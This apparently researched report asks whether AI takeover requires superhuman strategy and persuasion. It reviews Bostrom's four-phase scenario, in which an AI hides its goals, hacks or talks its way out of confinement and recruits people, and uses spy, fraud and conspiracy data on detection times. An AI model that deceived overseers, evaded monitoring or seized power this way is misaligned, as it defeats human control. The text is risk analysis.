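# Which steps of the AI catastrophe argument need superhuman strategic and social ability

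## What does the takeover argument say, and where does it assume superhuman skill?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize enough power that humans can no longer decide their own future. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes AI gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to cause the second. A takeover need not kill anyone. Chimpanzees are the usual comparison, since they are still alive but humans decide where and how they live.

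Most people who fear an AI takeover describe the same sequence of steps. Companies and governments build very capable AI because it is useful and their rivals are building it too. Some of these systems turn out to be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. A misaligned AI that understands its situation can work out that people would retrain it or switch it off if they knew, so it behaves well and hides its goals. Meanwhile, it gathers power in the form of money, computing hardware, access to other machines, and people who will act for it. When people notice, they fail to stop it. They then lose control permanently, because an AI in control would not let anyone take it back.

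The standard reason to expect an AI with an odd goal to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Philosophers dispute how far this goes. Power could be useful for many goals without AI systems pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the takeover argument needs a strong version of the thesis that its defenders have not established. This dispute is about motive, and the question of skill arises once one grants that some AI would try to disempower humanity.

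The basic argument doesn't specify how skilled the AI has to be, but most people who make it in public assume superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, sorts speakers' reasoning into chains. Among the pessimistic chains, 14 from 12 speakers involved a misaligned superintelligence that eliminates humanity. Another six, from four speakers, involved an intelligence gap, in which an AI far cleverer than people can predict and exploit them, so they can neither control it nor negotiate with it. Arguments that the loss would be permanent also tend to assume superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment is irreversible. The paper also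 cites the claim that a system thinking faster and better than a human could probably take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal.

The introductory site AISafety.info is clearer than most sources that the takeover argument depends on superhuman skill. It says that a weak AI that wants control of the world might just obey, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and only a sufficiently capable one would try to seize control, using superhuman persuasion and strategy among other things.

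### Superpowers and the covert phase

The best-known full version of the takeover argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to a system trying to take over the world.

| Superpower | What it covers | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and programming | Making itself more intelligent |
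| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people's minds, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruiting human help, talking its way out of confinement, swaying states and organizations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Escaping, stealing money and computing power, hijacking infrastructure |
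| Technology research | Designing advanced technology | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Buying influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom defines each superpower relative to others' ability. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, an AI must substantially exceed the rest of civilization combined. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, its skill must be high compared with that of the people on the other side, such as rivals, targets of influence and security experts. (*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, applies the first standard to all six superpowers, which is stricter than the book.) An AI could therefore meet the standard for social manipulation without being superhuman, since one that persuades only as well as the best human persuader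 would still outclass nearly everyone it talks to.

Bostrom's takeover story has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed" AI that can improve its own intelligence. In the second, it becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself until it is superintelligent and has all six superpowers. In the third, it prepares covertly. It works out a robust long-term plan, and Bostrom rules out any plan that present-day humans could see was bound to fail. It hides how capable it has become and acts cooperative and docile. If its makers keep it on an isolated computer, it persuades a gatekeeper to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. It earns or steals money and buys computing power. To act in the physical world, it hijacks robots and automated laboratories, pays for services, or recruits human collaborators, who may be willing, paid, deceived or threatened. The fourth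 phase, which is overt, begins when the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. It might open with a strike using a weapon the AI secretly developed and spread around the world.

In Bostrom's story, the AI has superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion before it has to fool anybody. He also thinks that whoever controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate the world against all opposition. Because the AI always has more than enough skill, the story gives little idea of how much each step needs.

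Bostrom does separate the skills in one scenario, which he retells from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. An AI learns enough about protein folding to design useful molecules, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and gets one person to mix the vials that arrive in the post. The mixture forms a primitive nanotechnology, which the AI uses to build better nanotechnology. Bostrom points out that only the engineering in this plan is superhuman. People trick gullible strangers over the internet every day, and a human thought up the scheme.

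This concession is real but smaller than it looks, because sketching a plan is much easier than getting it past people who are watching for it, and nobody in the scenario is watching. The plan also requires deceiving only one person. A plan that depended on thousands of people, or on a few well-guarded ones, would require much more social skill from the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a rogue AI would have to rely on humans for physical work until robots are as dexterous and common as people. The paper also grants that people have some defenses against manipulation by other people, and says the danger lies in methods quite unlike the ones they are prepared for. An AI limited to human methods would therefore face those defenses.

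### Versions that ask for less

Not everyone builds the argument on superintelligence. The most careful statement of a less demanding version comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities that also make and carry out plans and understand what power would do for them.
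2. There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects (collectively, say, more than $1 trillion of damage).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
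6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Carlsmith put the first three steps at 65%, 80% and 40%, and the whole argument at about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. The first three multiply to about 21%, so the original 5% implies a roughly one-in-four chance that the remaining steps, including the contest between humans and AI, all hold if the first three do. He treats all of his estimates as tentative.

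The argument's main assumption about skill is that the system has "advanced capabilities", which Carlsmith defines as outperforming the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. He says this is a weaker condition than human-level AI, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. A system would meet it if it surpassed every human at hacking and biology but only matched the best humans at politics and persuasion. The system must also understand power, but only well enough to judge about as well as humans can what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

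Carlsmith also does not assume a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise from one level of AI ability to a much higher one. He distinguishes it from other things people often confuse with it, including a sudden break from past trends, one actor pulling far ahead of the rest, and an AI that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks any of these could make matters worse, but that serious risk could arise without them.

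Carlsmith set a low threshold to catch every system worth worrying about, and he acknowledges that it also catches some that might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He writes that getting from seeking power to keeping it is "non-trivial". Outperforming the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, does not mean outperforming the best human collectives with the best available technology, which may include AI that is on their side. He also expects fewer warning shots (contained incidents that show people an AI is seeking power or deceiving them) as systems become more strategic, because such systems can better forecast which attempts people would catch.

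Carlsmith's premises require AI to be better than humans in some fields, but the background picture is of agents much more intelligent than humans. In a shorter version of the report, he compares building AI to creating a second advanced species, potentially much more powerful than our own. He acknowledges in a footnote that the background picture may require a fuller automation of human abilities than the premises do.

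The philosopher Leonard Dung starts from the same low bar and defends a stronger conclusion. He distinguishes three levels of AI. "Powerful AI" is better than humans in some domains that bring significant power, which is Carlsmith's condition. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is better than humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. This is a demanding definition, since other writers use "AGI" for AI that only matches humans. Superintelligence is vastly better than humans in these capacities, by a margin like the one between humans and dogs. Dung argues that virtually any superintelligence, a typical AGI, and many kinds of powerful AI could disempower humanity. By "could" he means that the AI would succeed if it tried.

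Dung's reasons have little to do with cunning. Signals travel far faster in computers than in neurons, AI does not get tired, and copies can coordinate almost instantly. Whoever has enough hardware to train such a system can probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. The system might help design its own more capable successors, and people might give it control of infrastructure or weapons without being asked. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, makes a related argument based on the number of AIs, and assumes they are no more than human-level.

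Dung also argues by analogy that, since humans came to dominate other mammals because of superior cognitive capacities, a being sufficiently superior to humans in enough important domains should be able to dominate humans. This is weaker support than the list of advantages. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, makes a similar objection to Bostrom, suggesting that a superintelligence might stand to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no corresponding power over it. Even if the analogy holds, it concerns a species that planned and cooperated better than its rivals, and an AI with no edge in strategy or social skill would not have that advantage over us.

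Dung includes planning and social cognition among the capacities in his definitions, so an AI no better at them than the best humans would normally fall short of AGI as he defines it. It could still be powerful AI, his lowest level. His claim that this level may suffice therefore matters most for such an AI, but it is also his most limited claim, since he applies it to many powerful AIs and not to all.

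### What "human-level" means

Carlsmith complains that "human-level" can refer to the average human, the best human or any human at all. He prefers an economic reading, in which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. For strategy and social skill, there are at least four possible standards. The first is the average person, who can tell a plausible lie and plan a house move. The second is the professional, such as a diplomat or an intelligence officer, who does this sort of work against people trained to resist it. The third is the best individuals, the few strategists, deceivers and political operators who outdo their fellow professionals. The fourth is the best organizations, such as a good general staff or intelligence service. They can do things that no individual can, because their members divide the work and check each other's mistakes, and because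 they retain what former members learned.

In this report, an AI has human-level strategic and social ability if it is no better at planning, deception, persuasion and politics than the most able individual humans, whatever it can do in other fields. Using the average person as the standard would make the argument too easy to dismiss, since hardly anyone thinks a schemer of average skill could take over the world. Using the best organization would include abilities that no individual human has. The best-individual standard is already generous to the AI, because the best liar, the best general and the best politician are different people, and one AI could equal all of them. The standard limits the skill of a single system but not the number of copies running.

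Supposing that an AI is "only human-level" in strategy and social skill sets no limit on its technical ability. AI in late 2026 is very uneven. It is far beyond any human in some technical work, but mixed in strategy and social skill. An AI that fits the supposition might therefore also be the best mathematician or hacker that has ever existed.

Bostrom thought profiles like this were conceivable, and gave the example of a large collective of human-like minds with superhuman economic output and no superhuman strategic skill. But he thought the gap might not last, because an AI good enough at improving AI could develop the social and political skills it lacked.

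## Which steps weaken if the AI is no better at strategy than the best humans?

Suppose that, at least for a while, an AI remains better than anyone alive at research or writing software, but only as good as the most gifted people at planning, lying, persuasion and politics. This would mainly weaken the takeover argument's explanation of why the AI would win. The explanation of why people would build such a system, and why it might want power, would hardly change.

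The table below sorts the steps into three groups. A step is untouched if the case for it never relied on the AI outwitting people. It is weakened if outwitting people was a main reason to expect it. It needs a substitute if it fails unless something replaces superhuman cunning, and something else, such as money, numbers or technical skill, could do so. Some of these placements are judgment calls.

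| Step | Without superhuman strategy and social skill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI becomes possible | Untouched | It can be superhuman in research or hacking alone |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to build it | Untouched | It does useful work, and rivals are building it too |
| Alignment is difficult | Mostly untouched | Training can produce the wrong goals however cunning the AI is |
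| The AI sees that power would help it | Untouched | This takes only ordinary understanding |
| It hides its goals | Weakened | People have long experience of deceivers this good |
| It gets money, hardware and access to machines | Needs a substitute | Hacking or paid work could provide them |
| It gets people to help | Needs a substitute | Pay, threats or people's own motives must replace superhuman persuasion |
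| Its long plan works the first time | Weakened | Superhuman foresight was the reason to expect this |
| It defeats human opposition | Weakened | Some of its opponents plan as well as it does |
| It gains a decisive strategic advantage | Weakened | It cannot get one by out-planning everybody |
| It keeps control for good | Needs a substitute | Copies that never die or desert might do what political genius would have done |
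| The loss of control is a catastrophe | Untouched | This concerns the value of what humans lose |

Alignment is only "mostly" untouched because a misaligned AI might get deployed by fooling people during testing, and a less skilled deceiver would fool them less often. But Carlsmith lists ways people could deploy a misaligned AI without being deceived by it. The system might be so useful that its makers deploy it with a mistaken idea of how well they can predict or control it. A company might also know about the danger and go ahead anyway, because others would suffer most of the harm or because a rival was about to do the same.

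Wanting power also takes little skill. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone can imagine running every business in the world, though nobody could do it. An AI could likewise see that controlling the world would help it, long before it had any way to gain control. It might not try at that point, because poor odds of success would give it a reason to wait.

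The concealment step weakens more once the AI starts gathering power. While it behaves well and waits, it only has to hide its intentions. When it gathers power, it must also hide its activities, and Carlsmith notes that developing technology or manufacturing things can take large facilities, which people tend to notice.

### Two meanings of "capable"

"Capable of disempowering humanity" can mean two things, and where these doubts belong in the argument depends on which is meant. Dung's argument has five premises: by 2100, humanity can build AI capable of permanently disempowering it; humanity will build such AI; some of it will be misaligned; some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity; and if it tries, it will succeed. He defines "capable" strongly, so that an AI is capable of something only if it would succeed if it tried. In this sense, he says, the chess champion Magnus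 Carlsen is capable of beating him, because Carlsen would win if he tried, even though he might lose on purpose. Given this definition, the last premise is nearly a tautology, as Dung acknowledges, and adds only the date.

So someone who doubts that a human-level strategist would win is disputing the first premise, that humanity can build AI this capable, rather than the last. Dung answers objections to the first premise mainly by arguing that AGI is feasible. He takes it as clear that sufficiently intelligent AI could disempower humanity if it could also copy itself and coordinate quickly. But the dispute is over whether this holds for an AI that is no better at strategy than the best humans, which would normally fall short of his definition of AGI.

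On a weaker, probabilistic reading, an AI is capable of takeover if it would have a non-negligible chance of succeeding. Dung sets this reading aside because he wants to show that disempowerment will happen and not only that it might. This reading makes the first premise much easier to accept, but it turns the last one into a substantial claim about how often takeover attempts succeed, which needs its own evidence.

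Suppose an AI with human-level strategy would succeed in one takeover attempt out of ten. On the strong reading, where "capable of takeover" means that an attempt would succeed, this AI isn't capable and so doesn't support the first premise. It is capable on the weak reading, which requires only some chance of success, but then the last premise fails nine times in ten. The risk is the same on both readings, as long as the argument uses one of them throughout. It would be a mistake to argue that an AI has some chance of taking over and then conclude that it would.

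Carlsen would beat a philosopher every time, but against another of the world's best players he wins some games, loses some and draws many. In Dung's sense, neither player is capable of beating the other. An AI that only matches the best human strategists is in much the same position against them, so the probabilistic reading suits it better.

### Multiplying the steps

If a takeover has to go through several steps, moderate doubts about each one make the whole takeover much less likely. In an invented example, an AI has a 0.5 chance of hiding its goals for long enough, a 0.5 chance of then gathering the resources it needs, a 0.3 chance of beating the people who try to stop it, and a 0.4 chance of keeping control afterwards. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of success. If superhuman skill raised each one to 0.95, the product would be 81%. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, but they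 illustrate why the assumption about skill matters so much, since it raises all four at once.

Small obstacles have the same effect if there are enough of them. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suggests that a would-be world ruler faces perhaps a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping him. His chance of getting past them all would be about 1 in 23,000.

Multiplying the chances of the steps is only correct if each number is the chance of a step *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. People often estimate each step on its own instead, which can give a badly wrong answer if the steps are correlated. Suppose the four numbers in the example are averages over two equally likely situations. In one, the AI is strong for its time and its opponents are disorganized, and the chances are 0.9, 0.9, 0.55 and 0.75. In the other, the AI is weak and its opponents are alert,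 and the chances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The averages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, as before, but the chance that all four steps succeed is about 17%, more than five times the 3% you get by multiplying the averages. An AI that has already fooled everyone is probably in the first situation, so its later steps are more likely to succeed than they seemed at the start.

Correlation can raise the total to at most 30%, the probability of the least likely step. It can also lower the total, because steps can work against each other. For example, the more resources an AI gathers, the harder it is to hide. If the conflict were strong enough, the total could fall to zero. For the superhuman AI, with four steps at 95% each, the total must lie between 80% and 95%, so it hardly matters how the steps are correlated. For the human-level AI, people could agree on all four probabilities and still disagree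 about whether the total is close to zero or close to 30%.

One reason to expect positive correlation is that several safeguards may rely on the same infrastructure, institutions, information or technical assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating safeguards as statistically independent for this reason. If a company's monitoring and a government's inspections both used the same AI model, for example, whatever fooled one would probably fool the other. A schemer of human ability would also benefit from such shared weaknesses.

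Carlsmith's estimate multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises. After the first three, he puts 65% on AI systems seeking power in ways that do large-scale damage, 40% on this growing into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and 95% on that being an existential catastrophe. Strategic skill matters most for the 40% step. He stresses that a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the complete disempowerment of humanity. If the 40% were 10%, his overall estimate would fall from about 5% to a little over 1%.

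His 40% estimate already covers systems with a range of abilities, presumably including some superhuman strategists, so this doesn't correct it. He gives no separate figure for systems with only human-level strategy, though it would presumably be lower.

He also lists several ways this method can mislead. People find it hard to imagine fully believing the earlier premises, so they treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding premises lowers the total. And a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. Merging premises can have the opposite effect, because it can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he reworked the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he doubts this proves much because he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

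### Skilled compared with whom?

An AI's chance of success depends on both its ability and who is trying to stop it. Carlsmith cites a distinction that the engineer Eric Drexler drew in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) between "supercapabilities", which are abilities far above the human level, and "superpowers", which are advantages over everyone else. An AI that finds software flaws better than any human ever has would have a supercapability, but it would not have a superpower if the people defending the world's networks were running an equally good AI.

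Carlsmith expects that by the time dangerous systems exist, people will have much better ways to detect and restrain them, partly with the help of other AI. A power-seeking AI might also have to fight or bargain with other misaligned systems. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, adds that the human level keeps rising because people keep getting better tools. Her example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) is an AI agent that makes art, which would be much faster than a human artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who used the new image generators. She thinks agents would keep an edge in rapid exchanges, where stopping to use a tool takes time. The delay hardly matters for a large one-off decision such as choosing a mortgage, where a person has time to get out a calculator.

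An AI that is no better at strategy than the best humans would be less likely to succeed by outthinking everyone, since its opponents would include people who are just as good and use AI of their own.

Relative power can also favor the AI. An AI with human-level strategic ability can beat opponents who are divided or distracted, or who have handed important work over to machines. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and were also driving most scientific, technological and economic growth. In that situation, no single system would have to plan better than the best humans. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that specialized ability, wide deployment and influence over important decisions could make a system highly consequential even if it isn't broadly superior to people. They don't think this shows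 that a moderately capable system could cause a permanent catastrophe. To show that, one would have to explain how the harm gets past the safeguards and why people could never recover.

### Does individual intelligence bring power?

Grace thinks people misunderstand where human power comes from when they infer from the comparison with chimpanzees that whoever is cleverest ends up in charge. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, who is of average ability and lives in America today. Alice might spend a whole day fetching water, whereas Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's intelligence, shared and saved up over many generations.

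The writer David Chapman makes the same point using history. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution rather than an increase in innate intelligence. He says the same of the enormous growth in human power since the Industrial Revolution.

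Grace argues that being somewhat cleverer than everyone else brings much less advantage than one might expect. A person twice as smart as anyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good, only a larger share of what everyone can buy. She points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She is writing about AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so if she is right, her argument should apply at least as strongly to an AI that only equals the best humans at strategy.

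She allows an exception for fields where society can do no more than its best individual. If no human can solve a mathematical problem, human society can't solve it either, so the first AI to solve it surpasses society as a whole. An AI with human-level strategy could still have this kind of advantage in mathematics or hacking.

What people can do with society's knowledge also depends on whether others let them have a job, money, legal rights and an audience. Humans could deny any of these to an AI. If its owners keep the proceeds from its work, for example, the AI doesn't get richer by doing that work well.

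Among people today, intelligence seems to help only moderately. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Comparisons between humans are the relevant ones if an AI's strategic ability is within the human range. For a much cleverer AI, one objection is that all humans are about equally intelligent, so comparing them reveals little about what it could do. Grace disagrees, and uses chess as an example. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while the guesses she found for the gap between amateur and random play ranged from 400 to 2,800. This is thin evidence, and chess is unusual in how little besides skill affects the result.

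Culture alone can't explain human dominance, because chimpanzees had just as much time to develop it. Human brains are about three times as heavy as theirs, and humans have evolved adaptations for language and teaching. Better brains may have let culture accumulate, even if they gave humans little power until it had accumulated.

Needing a culture may not hold an AI back much, since it can learn from ours. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which would put it in a stronger position than its individual intelligence suggests. She also thinks a lot depends on the total amount of thinking that AI systems do. They probably couldn't take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilizations.

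Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think AI would reach large numbers very quickly. They explain why in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Like Dung, they base this on copying, which is almost immediate, whereas raising and educating a human takes decades. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025, soon after its release. They put little weight on the comparison with a human population, because they doubt one copy will ever be much like one person. They also think AI could use humanity's computers, factories and laboratories until it had built something better.

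This answers the worry about numbers well, because hundreds of thousands of copies that have read most of what humans have written are not in Alice's position. It answers the worry about access less well, because people own the computers and factories and can refuse to let an AI use them. The copies would also have to work together, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that today's copies don't all do so. Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a superintelligence when they say it wouldn't be especially hard to go from borrowing human industry to being self-sufficient. An AI with human-level strategy could copy itself just as easily, but it would have to make that transition against people who planned as well as it did.

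*How dangerous is human-level AI?* asks why no ambitious human has ever taken over the world and which of the reasons would also apply to an AI. Several might not, since an AI may never get exhausted as people do, and one that can copy itself is much harder to kill than a person, who can die in a car accident. It could also experiment on its copies, while people can't inspect or rewrite their own brains. But competition would hold an AI back as it does people. Others quickly seize any opportunity to get ahead, allies want a share of the gains, and people tend to restrain anyone who gains too much. If one human-level AI existed, there would probably be many others competing for the same opportunities. The essay concludes that such an AI could be more or less dangerous than an individual human, depending on its circumstances.

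One commenter thinks the main obstacle to a human ruling the world is that power comes almost entirely from other humans, and that nobody has yet created a position of world dictator to fill. The commenter adds that a ruler with enough AI to do the work would no longer need other humans.

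## How long do human moles, frauds and conspiracies stay hidden?

A misaligned AI that seeks power has to hide its goals until it is strong enough to act openly. If it deceives people only as well as the best humans do, the record of human deceivers gives some idea of how long it could hide them. The best evidence comes from spies inside governments, fraud inside companies, and groups who shared a secret.

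### Spies

PERSEREC, a personnel security research center in the US Department of Defense, keeps a database of Americans who spied on their own country. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to compare 209 people by when they began. Most of them passed secrets to a foreign government, or tried to, but some were leakers or people who broke export laws.

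| Time spent spying | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intercepted first) | 9% | 39% | 28% | 26% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% | 29% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% | 27% |

About a quarter of the spies in Herbig's data never managed to pass anything on, and about a quarter lasted at least five years. Many of those who failed had little chance of succeeding. Herbig attributes the large number of failures in the 1980s to young enlisted men who volunteered for the money and usually failed. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997), a study of 139 Americans charged with spying, describes one who threw a parcel of secrets into the grounds of the Soviet embassy, where the staff took it for a bomb and had the fire department remove it. At least 16 others since 1976 had telephoned the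 embassy or walked in, but the FBI intercepted them all. Excluding those who never passed anything on, 36% of the remaining 155 spies in Herbig's data lasted five years or more, which is probably a better guide to how a competent spy does.

The most successful spies lasted much longer than that. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. He never told his handlers his name, and the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer instead. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for material from the KGB's file on him, which included a recording of his voice.

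Aldrich Ames of the CIA was much less careful and still lasted almost nine years, from April 1985 to February 1994. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of $62,000 a year. The Soviets also partly gave him away by quickly arresting the agents he had named, which showed the CIA that something was wrong. According to Taylor and Snow, the FBI was looking for a mole in the CIA by 1987, gave up in 1989, started again in 1991 and identified Ames in March 1993. It then took almost another year to collect enough evidence for a trial.

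Ana Montes, a senior analyst of Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, worked for Cuban intelligence for about 16 years before the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She memorized documents at the office and typed them up at home. She spied out of conviction, so she had no unexplained wealth for anyone to notice. A colleague became suspicious, and an investigator interviewed her in 1996 but let the matter drop. He thought of her again in 2000, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent.

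Like Hanssen, about half of the Americans with security clearances who were arrested for espionage had been exposed by a defector or a source inside the foreign service they worked for, according to *Treason 101*, a US government security briefing. Being clever doesn't prevent this, because a spy can't control who else in that service is informing. An AI that worked only for itself would have no foreign service to expose it. Most of the other half were caught through routine surveillance, by a friend or spouse, or through their own mistakes. Taylor and Snow were amazed at how poor most spies' technique was, and worried that a highly skilled spy might be very hard to catch.

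### Fraud

People who defraud their employers are usually caught sooner. The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body whose members investigate fraud. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud ran for 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees.

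Frauds by senior people stay hidden much longer. The median fraud lasted 8 months if an ordinary employee committed it, 14 months if a manager did, and 23 months if an owner or executive did. The simpler explanation is that fewer people check executives' work, though executives may also be better liars. Monitoring matters too. Frauds that companies found through surveillance or monitoring had typically run for 6 months, compared with 24 months for frauds they learned about from the police.

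The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it involved one person, two, or three or more. This does not fit easily with the idea that every extra person makes a secret harder to keep. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily, which could offset the added risk that somebody talks. Over the same median duration, groups of three or more caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for people acting alone.

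The best-known long fraud is Bernard Madoff's, in which he paid existing investors with money from new ones. He said it began in the early 1990s, but it may have begun decades earlier. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos began warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, in 2000. The SEC looked into Madoff's business several times and missed the fraud. The scheme ended in December 2008, when the financial crisis led clients to ask for more money than he had. Madoff confessed to his sons, who told the authorities.

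All of these frauds were eventually detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest US audit firms, after the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed companies had been Andersen clients. These companies all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious, and journalists and short sellers searched them for frauds like Enron's.

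The calculation compares former Andersen clients with other companies, counting only frauds that began before the scandal. Suppose frauds came to light at 3% of the other companies and 9% of the former Andersen clients. If both groups had cheated equally often, normal scrutiny was catching at most a third of the fraud, because even the closer scrutiny of Andersen's former clients must have missed some. The real data gave a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

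The method fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with, but Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no difference between Andersen and other auditors. A bigger limitation is that they measure alleged misconduct, because companies nearly always settle these cases before a court can decide whether anyone intended to deceive. The estimate also ranges from 29% to 52%, depending on which of four measures of fraud is used. Even so, closer scrutiny seems to have uncovered two or three times as much fraud, although the people committing it were no less skilled than before.

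### Grimes's model of conspiracies

Spies and embezzlers don't usually work in large groups. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes 2016, PLOS ONE) presents a mathematical model of how long a group of any size can keep a secret. Grimes built the model to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings.

The model assumes that each person who knows the secret has the same small probability *p* of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak exposes everything. If *N* people know, the probability that at least one of them leaks in a given year is

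φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes uses φ as the rate of exposure per year. If the size of the group stays constant, the probability that the secret is out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*)

To estimate *p*, he used three secrets that insiders had exposed. One was the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, which he counted as 30,000 people for 6 years. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis (6,700 people for 25 years). The last was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests (500 people for 6 years). He assumed the probability of exposure had reached 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved for *p*. This gave about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 245 in a million for the FBI tests.

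Here is what the model predicts for a small group and a large one over ten years:

| People who know | Exposed within 10 years, lowest *p* | Exposed within 10 years, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 33% | More than 99.9% |

For example, with 10,000 people and the lowest *p*, φ is about 0.04 per year. Over ten years φ*t* is 0.4, so the risk of exposure is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Grimes used the lowest *p* to be generous to the conspirators. With that value, a group can have at most 1,257 members to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for ten years, and at most 125 to do so for a century.

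The original paper contained a mathematical error. Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as their members die, and he put the changing size of the group into the formula for a constant one. As a result, the probability that the secret had come out could go *down*. For a group of 5,000, it peaked at 38% after 29 years and then fell, as if a secret could become secret again. Five weeks later, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φ*t* with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk from each moment:

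*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(*s*) d*s*)

The correction makes no difference when the group stays the same size, so the table above still holds.

It also left another problem in place. The model uses φ as a rate, but φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so even a conspiracy of a billion people would have a 37% chance of surviving its first year and would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. That is why Grimes's results for the largest imaginary conspiracies all fall between three and four years. The problem barely affects the results for small groups. His later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same definition of φ.

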